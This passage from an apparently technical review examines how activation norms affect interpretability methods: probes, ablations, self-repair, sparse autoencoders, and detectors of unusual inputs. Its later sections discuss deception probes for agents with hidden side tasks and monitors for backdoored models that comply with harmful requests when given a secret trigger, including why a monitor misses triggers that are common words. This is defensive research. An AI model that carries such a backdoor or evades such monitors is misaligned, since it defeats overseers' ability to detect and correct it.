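| Divide each layer by a fixed number | Yes | None |
| Standardise each coordinate using training data | Yes | None |
| Standardise separately for each model or dataset | Yes | Differences in average and scale between models or datasets |
| Divide each activation by its norm | No | The norm |
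| Apply the model's own RMSNorm | No | The norm, and any coordinate with a gain of zero |
| Apply the model's own LayerNorm | No | The norm, the mean of the coordinates, and any coordinate with a gain of zero |
| Recalibrate the threshold | Yes | None |

Standardising is the step most easily mistaken for a cure. It subtracts each coordinate's training mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its training standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Both are fixed numbers, so, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) shows for its hallucination detector, the result is still a linear probe on the raw activation:

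$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + b \;=\; \tilde w \cdot h + \tilde b, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}, \quad \tilde b = b - \tilde w \cdot \mu.$$

The score is $r\,(\tilde w \cdot u) + \tilde b$, which still depends on the norm. Subtracting the mean can even make the predicted class depend on the norm. If $b = 0$ and $\tilde w \cdot \mu = 4$, then $\tilde b = -4$, as in the opening example. Standardising is still useful in training, because without it the L2 penalty favours coordinates with high variance, just as it favours late layers.

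Recomputing the means and standard deviations for each new source removes an overall change of scale. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) standardises activations separately for each model, so that its probe can't use their scale to tell models apart. This also removes real differences between sources. If 80 per cent of the answers in a new batch are deceptive, subtracting the batch's mean makes a typical deceptive answer look close to neutral.

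Dividing by the norm solves the problem in the opening example, because the score becomes $w \cdot u + b$. It would be the wrong choice for a property that the norm reflects. The model's own RMSNorm differs mainly in that it also applies learned gains. If no gain is zero, a linear probe can undo the gains by adjusting its weights, so probes on either version can represent the same classifiers. They may still learn different ones, because coordinates with small gains need larger weights, which the L2 penalty discourages.

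In *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), a study of image models, the best place to probe depended on how much the new images differed from the model's original training data. Probing worked better on the output of the LayerNorm before the feed-forward network when the difference was negligible, and on activations inside the feed-forward network when it was large. This suggests that probing after normalisation doesn't by itself make a probe robust, although these two sites differ in much more than the norm.

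Recalibration moves a probe's threshold without changing the probe itself. In a test on new prompts, Lee and colleagues set the threshold for their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models so that 5 per cent of a sample of harmless prompts would exceed it. Balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, rose from 60 to 71 per cent on average. The false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts was 4 to 9 per cent. Recalibration made some probes worse, and in a model fine-tuned on harmless data it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. It also requires new harmless examples every time the model or its inputs change.

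Comparing two probe scores can eliminate the constant. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model a question, such as whether it answered truthfully, supply the answer "Yes." in one copy of the transcript and "No." in another, and subtract one score from the other. For a linear probe, $b$ cancels, so multiplying both norms by the same factor changes the size of the difference but not its sign. An alarm threshold other than zero would still need recalibrating.

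### What published probes do

Among the deception and safety probes published in 2025 and 2026 whose preprocessing is clear, most keep the activation norm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reads Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream before normalisation, and the linear probes that Kramár and colleagues describe apply their weights directly to the activations. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) says that most earlier work also trained linear probes on raw activations.

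The main alternative is to standardise activations using means and standard deviations from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does this for deception probes, and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) does it for error detection. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), a safety monitor for language models that generate text by gradually refining it, standardises either over all refinement steps together or at each step separately. Standardising each step separately removes average differences in scale between steps, but a prompt that increases the norm of all its activations would still shift the scores. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) saves the training means and standard deviations with each probe and reuses them on other datasets. This scales the probe's inputs consistently, but any difference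 in norm between the datasets remains in them.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same deception or safety probe with and without normalisation. Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest, with the EFC probe, which discards the norm, and the axial probe, which keeps it. On held-out examples from their own dataset, EFC had an AUROC of 0.997 and the axial probe 0.998. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, EFC caught more side-task steps than any other probe for five of nine agents with hidden side tasks. A deception probe can evidently perform well without the norm. It is unknown whether keeping the norm would have helped EFC, because the two probes also combine tokens and layers differently.

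## How does a change of norm affect ablation results?

An ablation usually changes an activation's norm as well as its content, and either change can affect the output. Suppose an activation of norm 10 is the sum of a component of norm 6 and a remainder perpendicular to it. Removing the component leaves a norm of $\sqrt{10^2 - 6^2} = 8$, so after the next normalisation step the remainder is 25 per cent larger than it would have been without the ablation.

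### Four ways to ablate

Zero ablation replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts. Resample ablation uses the output that the same component produced on a different, usually unrelated text. Directional ablation works on the whole activation and subtracts whatever lies along a unit vector $s$, no matter which components wrote it:

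$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot s)\,s .$$

Directional ablation can shorten an activation but never lengthen it. With the other methods, the change in norm depends on the angles between the old output, its replacement and the rest of the stream. The table shows how much the next normalisation enlarges the rest of the stream when a head wrote a vector of length 6 and the rest has length 8. It assumes the replacement is perpendicular to the rest.

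| Replacement for the head's output | Enlargement if the output was perpendicular to the rest | Enlargement if its cosine with the rest was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 25% | 52% |
| Average output, length 3 | 17% | 42% |
| Output from an unrelated text, length 6 | 0% | 22% |

Zero ablation changes the norm most because it replaces the head's output with nothing. Mean ablation inserts the average output, which is short because outputs from different texts partly cancel. Resampling inserts a vector of ordinary length, but the norm still falls if the original output reinforced the stream and the new one doesn't. If the head's output partly opposed the rest of the stream (a cosine of −0.5), zeroing it lengthens the activation from 7.2 to 8, so the other content is 10 per cent smaller after normalization.

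Gemma 2 adds a further complication because it also normalises the output of each sub-layer. Suppose two heads in the same layer write perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, which sum to a vector of length 5. Zeroing the shorter one leaves a vector of length 4. The output normalisation rescales the sum to the same length in both cases, so the other head's write grows by 25 per cent before it reaches the residual stream.

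### How scale hides a contribution or invents one

The effect is easiest to see at the final normalisation, just before the model computes its logits. Suppose a component supplies a fraction $f$ of the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the final norm by a fraction $n$. If nothing else changes, the logit goes from $L$ to

$$L\,\frac{1-f}{1-n}.$$

The next table uses a logit of 10, measured relative to the average over all tokens, and the 20 per cent fall in norm from the opening example.

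| Share of the logit from the component | Logit after removal, scale held fixed | Logit after removal, scale free to change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 11.25 |
| 20% | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.25 |

Ablating a component can lower the norm of the activations, and normalization then scales up what remains. If the norm falls by 20 per cent, a component that supplied 20 per cent of the logit appears to do nothing, because the rescaling cancels the loss. One that supplied 10 per cent appears harmful, because the logit rises without it. A component that wrote nothing relevant to the answer seems to have been suppressing the answer, because the logit rises in that case too.

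Researchers often avoid this by keeping the final normalization scale at its original value, a method called direct logit attribution. The final activation is the sum of the components' outputs, so with the scale fixed, each logit is also a sum of definite contributions from each component.

The choice makes a large difference. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared these shares with the actual change in the logit when each head's output was subtracted from GPT-2 small's final activation and the scale was allowed to adjust. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average effect. A gap this large is plausible because most heads contribute little to the logit. If a head adds 0.1 to a logit of 15, a half per cent change in the norm moves the logit by 0.075.

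Both results are valid, but they measure different things. Keeping the scale fixed gives the part of the logit that comes from the head's output, while letting it vary gives how much the logit would change if that output were removed from the final activation.

### Self-repair through the final normalisation

When researchers ablate a useful attention head, the output often changes less than the head's direct effect would suggest. This is called self-repair, because something later in the network makes up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by ablating single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens of general text. They mainly used resample ablation and defined

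$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit at the original scale. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

They expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all the compensating. But self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run side by side, so that only the final normalisation comes after the head. For such a head,

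$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation divisors before and after the ablation. If the activation gets shorter, $S/S'$ is above 1 and all the existing logits grow.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because a head that strongly predicts the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components that predict it, so removing its output shortens the activation. They checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping to predict the correct token.

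They chose both heads because these heads show the effect well, and for at least one head in GPT-2 small, the three kinds of ablation changed the scale about equally. Even a small change can matter, though, since a ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits.

The paper's best-known figure, about 30 per cent, is normalisation's contribution to self-repair divided by the head's direct effect. The paper also uses it as normalisation's share of total self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and later parts of the network restore 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation's share is 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

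The averaging also inflates the figure. Self-repair varies enormously between tokens, so Rushing and Nanda counted every negative percentage as 0 and every one above 100 as 100. If normalisation restored 50 per cent of the direct effect on half the tokens and made its loss 50 per cent worse on the other half, the true average would be zero, but counting the negative values as 0 would give 25 per cent. They describe the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

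They also found that some MLP neurons contribute to self-repair. These neurons normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

### Later tests of self-repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether normalisation explains the best-documented case of self-repair. In that case, GPT-2 small relies heavily on three attention heads to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Removing them lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly triple their combined contribution.

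Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much more important each head becomes after the three main heads are ablated. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941. When they repeated the ablations with every normalisation divisor fixed at its original value, the AUROC rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, while the average increase for all other heads fell below zero. Changes in scale had therefore made unrelated heads look like backups, but did not explain most of the increase for the real backups.

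The result also doesn't depend simply on how much damage the ablation does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, performance loss and size of output change. Removing these sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40, no better than guessing.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates self-repair in GPT-2 XL into weaker suppression of the answer, larger contributions from the remaining components, and the change in the final scale. With ten heads ablated, self-repair totaled 0.97 logits. Larger contributions from the remaining components accounted for 0.51 of this, and the other two parts together accounted for 0.46.

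The smallest estimate for normalisation comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. Changing these neurons' values altered the contributions of many later components, but the change in final scale explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked.

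This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's results. Ahmad and colleagues mostly moved a neuron's value towards its value for the opposite answer, which doesn't necessarily shorten the activation, whereas deleting or replacing a helpful head's output usually does. They also measured changes in later components' contributions rather than how much of the head's lost effect returned. The older finding that normalisation can cause self-repair still holds, but there is no reason to expect the 30 per cent figure in other experiments.

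Ahmad and colleagues also show that zero ablation may not remove a signal at all. They place every replacement value $v$ on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite answer and 0 is the midpoint. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two values and $\Delta$ is the opposite value minus the normal one, the position is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, which is far beyond the opposite answer, and $\lambda = +4$ for the false statement, which makes the signal four times as strong. The problem is the replacement value, so holding the normalisation scale fixed would not correct it. Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the difference between the two statements.

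### Neurons that change confidence through the norm

Some components affect the output mainly through the scale, so an analysis that holds it fixed makes them look almost useless. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies one example, the entropy neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any particular token's logit directly, because they write almost entirely into directions that the final matrix, which turns the activation into logits, maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, only about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this.

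A vector in these directions still lengthens the activation. If a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 to an activation of norm 10, the norm rises to 11.2, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits by about 11 per cent. The tokens keep their ranking, but a gap of 6 logits between the top two narrows to 5.4. If those two are the only plausible tokens, the loss rises by 0.002 when the top token is correct and falls by 0.63 when the second is correct.

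To isolate this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its mean value and measured the change in loss twice. In one run the final scale could change, which gives the total effect (TE). In the other they kept the scale at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share that depends on normalisation is

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}.$$

The comparison used 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Normalisation accounted for around 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

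Entropy neurons reduce the loss from confident mistakes. When a 100-token passage is followed by an exact repeat, GPT-2 small becomes very confident during the repeat. When Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

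These neurons probably explain only part of what people mean by a model's confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that the evidence is about the calibration of output probabilities, not how a model forms a representation of its confidence while it answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. That conclusion is too strong if it rests on weights alone, since the same neuron could be active more often after post-training.

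### Does a changed norm explain autoencoder errors?

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking whether the model's predictions change. This is a kind of ablation, because it removes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Many autoencoders also shorten the activation, because the penalty that keeps most features at zero shrinks the active ones too.

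*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Gurnee with the finding that sparse autoencoder reconstructions do more damage than random errors of the same size. Gurnee used 2 million tokens and autoencoders for GPT-2 small's residual stream, and measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities stay the same. The controls separate the change in norm from the change in direction.

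| Replacement for the activation | What it tests | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Both changes together | High |
| Reconstruction rescaled to the original norm | Wrong direction alone | Slightly higher |
| Original activation rescaled to the reconstruction's norm | Wrong norm alone | Almost none |
| Random vector at the same distance from the original | A typical error of this size | 2.2 to 4.5 times lower than for the reconstruction |
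| Random vector with the same cosine to the original, at either norm | A typical change of direction | About the same as for the random vector at equal distance |

The smaller norm therefore does not explain the damage in the residual stream. This fits the fact that the next sub-layer's output depends only on the activation's direction.

For reconstructions of attention outputs, the damage was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of random errors, and the norm accounted for more of the difference in some layers. This is expected, because shortening an attention output without shortening the residual stream it is added to changes the direction of the sum.

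The random vectors in this experiment are norm-matched controls, and it matters which length they match. Suppose the activation has norm 10 and the reconstruction is off by a vector of length 4. A random error of length 4 is almost perpendicular to the activation, so it raises the norm to 10.8. But if the reconstruction error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the reconstruction has a norm of 9.2. Matching the cosine and then choosing the norm avoids this mismatch, though doing so made little difference in GPT-2 small.

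A reply to the experiment reported a partly different result. In the attention output of GPT-2 small's first layer, random changes did a lot of damage, more than the autoencoder did. But that test used much larger changes of direction, so autoencoders may do less damage than random errors when reconstructions are poor and more when reconstructions are good. Nothing in the reply suggests that the norm is responsible.

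A better objection is that random errors may do unusually little damage. If half of the dimensions had no effect on the model's output, half of a random error's squared length would have no effect either. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, this alone would make random errors half as damaging. That could explain a ratio of 2 but not one of 4.5, which would require almost 80 per cent of the dimensions to have no effect.

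Reconstruction errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its norm. Larger autoencoders mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. The excess damage is therefore more likely to come from what the reconstruction leaves out or adds than from its norm.

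### Models without normalisation

Removing normalisation is a more direct way to find out what it does. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that this is possible, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each activation's own standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. They also penalised differences in scale between tokens.

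After 300 to 800 training steps, the models without normalisation had a loss on web text 0.01 to 0.07 higher than models fine-tuned for equally long with it. On a second, unfiltered dataset, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130 instead of 2.4. Its median loss was almost unchanged at 1.09, so a very small number of sequences must have raised the average. Without a final normalisation, nothing limits the size of the logits, so a confident mistake can produce an extremely large loss.

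*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) explains why the final normalisation is the hardest to remove. While it is present, training can't lower the loss just by lengthening the final activation. Once it is removed, longer activations give larger logits, and training keeps enlarging the logits because this lowers the loss on tokens the model already gets right.

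Experiments on the models without normalisation confirm two of the older results. In these models, direct logit attribution agrees exactly with removing a head's output from the final activation, so normalisation did cause the 49 per cent discrepancy. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium increases the loss in the original model but has no effect in the version without normalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons but did not disable them.

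The model also became overconfident, with the entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons only partly explains this.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one run into another. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts in GPT-2 small and found that it was no more accurate without normalisation. Other non-linear parts of the network are probably responsible for the method's errors, which many researchers had blamed on normalisation.

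In GPT-2 Medium, removing normalisation also reduced the first token's norm from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30 per cent of their attention on this token fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. This is consistent with evidence from models trained from scratch that attention sinks don't require very large norms.

These models are not exact copies of the originals, so a head may have a different role in them. Repeating Rushing and Nanda's ablations on them would still be useful, because any self-repair that remained could not come from a change of scale.

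### Controls that separate content from scale

The most informative control is to run every ablation twice, once normally and once with the normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the original run. The difference between the two results is the effect of the changed scale. Stolfo and colleagues fixed only the final divisor, which is enough for a neuron in the last layer. For an earlier component, fixing the divisors at every later step, as Gong and colleagues did, is better because each later sub-layer also receives a rescaled input.

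Restoring the norm after an ablation does not achieve the same thing. The table uses the earlier example of an activation with norm 10 and a component of length 6.

| Procedure | Norm | Size of the remaining content at the next read |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | 8 | 125% |
| Remove it and rescale the activation to norm 10 | 10 | 125% |
| Replace it with an unrelated perpendicular vector of length 6 | 10 | 100% |
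| Remove it and keep the original divisor | 8 | 100% |
| Keep the component but use the divisor from the ablated run | 10 | 125% |

Rescaling the activation doesn't change the next sub-layer's input, because the normalisation step undoes it. Keeping the original divisor works, but it gives the next sub-layer an input 20 per cent shorter than any it received in training. Inserting an unrelated vector avoids that problem but adds content that may have its own effects. If these last two methods give the same result, neither side effect is likely to have caused it. The test in the last row changes only the scale and keeps all the content.

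A random control also has to match the ablation's effect on the norm. Removing a random direction is a poor comparison because it barely changes the norm. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it lowers a norm of 10 by only about 0.001. Adding a random vector of length 6 is also a poor comparison, because it raises the norm to 11.7 and shrinks the original content at the next read by 14 per cent.

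The ablation in the example turns the activation by 37 degrees and leaves it with a norm of 8. A matched control would turn the original activation by 37 degrees in a random direction and set its norm to 8. The control and the ablation both move the activation a distance of 6. If the real ablation changes the model's behaviour much more than many such controls do, the difference must come from the direction of the change, not from its size or its effect on the norm.

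## Can the norm reveal unusual inputs or edited activations?

The norm alone does not reliably reveal unusual inputs or edited activations. In tests on language models, it varies with too many other things, and a steering edit strong enough to be useful often leaves it within its normal range. Detectors that use direction do better, and dividing out the norm improves some of them.

### Why an unusual input might have an unusual norm

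The best reason to expect the norm to reveal unusual inputs comes from image classifiers. A classifier turns an image into a feature vector of norm $r$ and direction $u$, and scores each class $c$ as $r\,(w_c \cdot u)$. Suppose $w_c \cdot u$ is 0.5 for the right class and 0.3 for its only rival. The right class then gets a probability of 73 per cent at $r = 5$ and 98 per cent at $r = 20$. Training therefore rewards long vectors for images that the network can classify, but not for unfamiliar images.

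This reasoning applies poorly to language models because they normalise the final activation, so lengthening the activations of familiar text does not directly reduce the training loss. Entropy neurons even make the model less confident by lengthening the final activation.

A second possible link is the alignment between layers' writes. Sixteen perpendicular writes of length 1 add up to a vector of length 4. If each pair has a cosine of 0.1, the sum has length 6.3. Unfamiliar text might make the writes less aligned, which would shorten its activations. But unfamiliar input can also activate more hidden units and produce longer output vectors, as random vectors did in GPT-2 XL. We therefore can't determine from theory whether unusual text should have long or short activations.

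### Feature norms in image classifiers

Several groups used the norm to detect images unlike a classifier's training data before researchers studied this question in language models. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the norm at one block of the network as its score. The method makes artificial unusual images from familiar ones, then chooses the block with the largest ratio of familiar to unusual norms. It needs no real examples of unusual images, but the paper acknowledges that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate a network's filters.

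*T2FNorm* (2023) attributes the gap in norms to differences in which hidden units are active. The units respond to features of the training classes, so an image without those features activates fewer of them and produces a shorter vector. The paper proposes normalising features during training as a way to widen the gap.

A detector that models how likely each feature vector is could also reject an ordinary image because its feature norm is unusually high. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat. Normalising the features strongly improved the paper's results on images very different from the training data.

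*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used embedding length, among other measures, to find under-trained tokens, which are in a language model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training text. Weight decay can shrink the embedding of a token that training rarely updates. The signal depends on the training recipe, since some developers, including those of OLMo 2, exempt embeddings from weight decay. Embedding length also can't reveal an unusual combination of common tokens.

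### What Mahalanobis distance adds

The norm measures how far an activation lies from zero. Mahalanobis distance measures how far it lies from typical activations, and counts a deviation for more in a direction where activations rarely vary. For a classifier with class averages $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much features vary in each direction, the usual score is

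$$d^2(h) = \min_c\; (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

In a two-coordinate example, a single class has average $(50, 0)$. The standard deviations are 5 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

| Activation | Norm | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | 0 |
| (55, 0) | 55 | 1 |
| (49.75, 5) | 50 | 5 |

An alarm based on the norm would flag the second activation before the third, even though the second is only one standard deviation from the average and the third is five standard deviations away. This is because the third activation has an ordinary norm but a very unusual direction.

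Mahalanobis distance still depends partly on the norm. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why it detects unusual images well with some models and badly with others that classify equally well. In SwinV2-B, a model with 1,024 features, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they resembled the training data, so the detector missed unusual images with short vectors. It caught more unusual images when Müller and Hein lengthened the images' vectors, and fewer when they shortened them.

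The large number of dimensions helps explain this. In 1,024 dimensions, an ordinary vector has a squared distance of roughly 1,000 from the class average, because each dimension contributes about 1. If the class average is close to zero, halving the vector cuts its squared distance to about 250. An image with a vector this short could then deviate by nearly twice the usual amount, relative to the vector's length, and still look normal.

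The method also assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution of the same shape. The norms of vectors drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, with 1,024 independent coordinates of equal variance, would vary by only about 2 per cent. Müller and Hein found that the real norms in SwinV2-B varied far more than its fitted Gaussians predict, both within and between classes.

Dividing every feature vector by its norm before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance can improve the detection of unusual images. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, normalisation reduced the average share of unusual images that also passed from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent across 44 models. For SwinV2-B on one dataset, the share fell from 58.2 to 31.3 per cent. The unnormalised method also failed 10 of 17 tests with synthetic images such as plain colours, which tend to have short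 vectors, while the normalised method failed none.

Normalising made the results slightly worse for three models, two of which were trained with a recipe that already produces regular norms. So the benefit depends on how irregular the norms are. Müller and Hein also dispute the older claim that unusual images generally have smaller norms. They attribute that claim mostly to experiments with simple networks and very long training.

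Their tests cover only image models. In a language model, dividing by the norm would probably matter more for Gemma 2, whose norms vary widely, than for Llama. Language models' widths also make the covariance $\Sigma$ hard to estimate. At a width of 4,096, a plain estimate can't be inverted unless it is computed from more than 4,096 activations.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two image-based scores to detect wrong answers from language models, without using the covariance. One score is the distance from the final feature vector to the point where the model's preferred token would change, divided by the vector's length. On common-sense questions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this score had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for perplexity. This result provides little evidence about the norm, because the score uses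 the vector that goes into the output matrix, and Llama's final normalisation has already standardised that vector except for the learned gains. The main comparison also has no norm-only baseline.

### The length of a difference between two models

A monitor that has two versions of a model can compare their activations on the same text. If fine-tuning has given a model a hidden behaviour, inputs that trigger it might move the fine-tuned model's activation $h'$ unusually far from the base model's activation $h$. The length of this difference combines a change of norm with a change of direction:

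$$\lVert h' - h \rVert^2 = (r' - r)^2 + 2\,r\,r'\,(1 - \cos\varphi),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the two norms and $\varphi$ is the angle between the activations. If both norms are 50 and the angle is 10 degrees, the difference has length 8.7. It also has length 8.7 if the direction stays the same and the norm grows from 50 to 58.7, although the next sub-layer would then read the same input from both. At a norm of 100, the same 10-degree turn gives a difference of 17.4.

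*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this length as a baseline on five models with backdoors. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. An attacker planted the backdoor during reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also taught the model to refuse.

They took the activation at the middle layer, just before the model writes the first token of its answer. They didn't monitor every token because massive activations would have dominated the result. To set the threshold, they ran 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and added 0.01 to the 98th percentile of the difference lengths. The table shows the share of prompts that exceeded the threshold and the detection rate of their own method, which uses directions and had a false-positive rate below 2 per cent.

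| Model | Harmful prompts with the trigger | Harmful prompts without it | Ordinary chats | Direction-based method, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4% | 39.0% | 1.8% | 98.7% |
| trojan2 | 96.5% | 84.7% | 1.6% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.8% | 100% |
| trojan4 | 51.8% | 73.5% | 1.4% | 100% |
| trojan5 | 19.8% | 69.7% | 1.6% | 100% |

The low false-positive rate on ordinary chats is misleading because, in three of the five models, the alarm went off more often for harmful requests without the trigger than for those with it. If trojan3 received equal numbers of both kinds of request, only 14 per cent of the alarms would be for requests with the trigger.

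Zhong and Raghunathan explain that safety training and poisoning both move activations away from the base model's, so the length of the difference can't be used to tell which one caused it. Poisoning causes the larger difference in trojan1, but safety training does in trojan3. The trigger may even shrink the difference in some models, since a fine-tuned model that complies with a harmful request could resemble its base model more than one that refuses.

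Their own method uses the difference between the two models' weights. For two matrices in each layer, it finds the 20 output directions that fine-tuning changed most. While the model handles ordinary traffic, the method records the lowest and highest cosine between any token's activation and each direction. It then flags any prompt that produces a cosine outside one of these ranges.

This comparison gives the direction-based method an advantage, because it uses every token and hundreds of directions, while the baseline uses one token and one layer. But in trojan5, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it at the first answer token. Zhong and Raghunathan got very similar separations when they used dot products instead of cosines, so variation in the norm apparently mattered little there.

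Cosine ranges can miss a trigger that occurs in ordinary traffic, because they widen to include it. In another backdoored model, the method flagged only 27 per cent of triggered prompts before the answer began. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect the rate was low because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats.

### Measuring the angle instead

LatentBiopsy, a detector that Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, proposes, needs no harmful examples and no base model. It works in three steps:

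1. Run 200 safe prompts and find the direction $c$, of length 1, in which their last-token activations vary most.
2. For each new prompt, compute the angle between its activation and that direction, $\theta = \arccos(u \cdot c)$.
3. Compare $\theta$ with the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the safe prompts' angles. The score grows with $(\theta - \mu_0)^2/\sigma_0^2$, so angles that are too small count as much as angles that are too large.

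The tests used base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" variants of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Abliterated models have had the direction responsible for refusals removed. The AUROC for separating 520 harmful prompts from 520 safe ones was between 0.937 and 0.964, and removing the refusal direction changed this AUROC by at most 0.005. The AUROC for separating the harmful prompts from 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive was 1.000 in all six variants.

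One baseline is labelled "L2-norm" in the plots. The closest match among the methods the paper defines is the distance from the average safe activation, $\lVert h - \bar h \rVert$, which is not the norm itself. A larger value indicates harmful prompts at some layers and safe ones at others. In the instruction-tuned and abliterated variants of Qwen2.5, this baseline came close to the angle score at some layers but did not beat it.

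The sign change would make the baseline hard to use without harmful examples to show which side of the threshold is suspicious. But the angle score counts deviations on both sides, and the comparison would have been fairer if the distance baseline had done the same.

Llorente-Saguer also reports that the two model families have opposite geometries. In Qwen3.5, the harmful prompts have a larger average angle than the safe ones (1.80 radians compared with 1.17), while in Qwen2.5 they have a smaller one (about 1.34 compared with 1.82). This may be an artefact, because the direction of greatest variation, $c$, has no natural sign. Replacing $c$ with the equally valid $-c$ turns every angle $\theta$ into $\pi - \theta$. For Qwen3.5, that would give 1.34 for the harmful prompts and 1.97 for the safe ones, the same order as in Qwen2.5. The two-sided score is the same for either sign.

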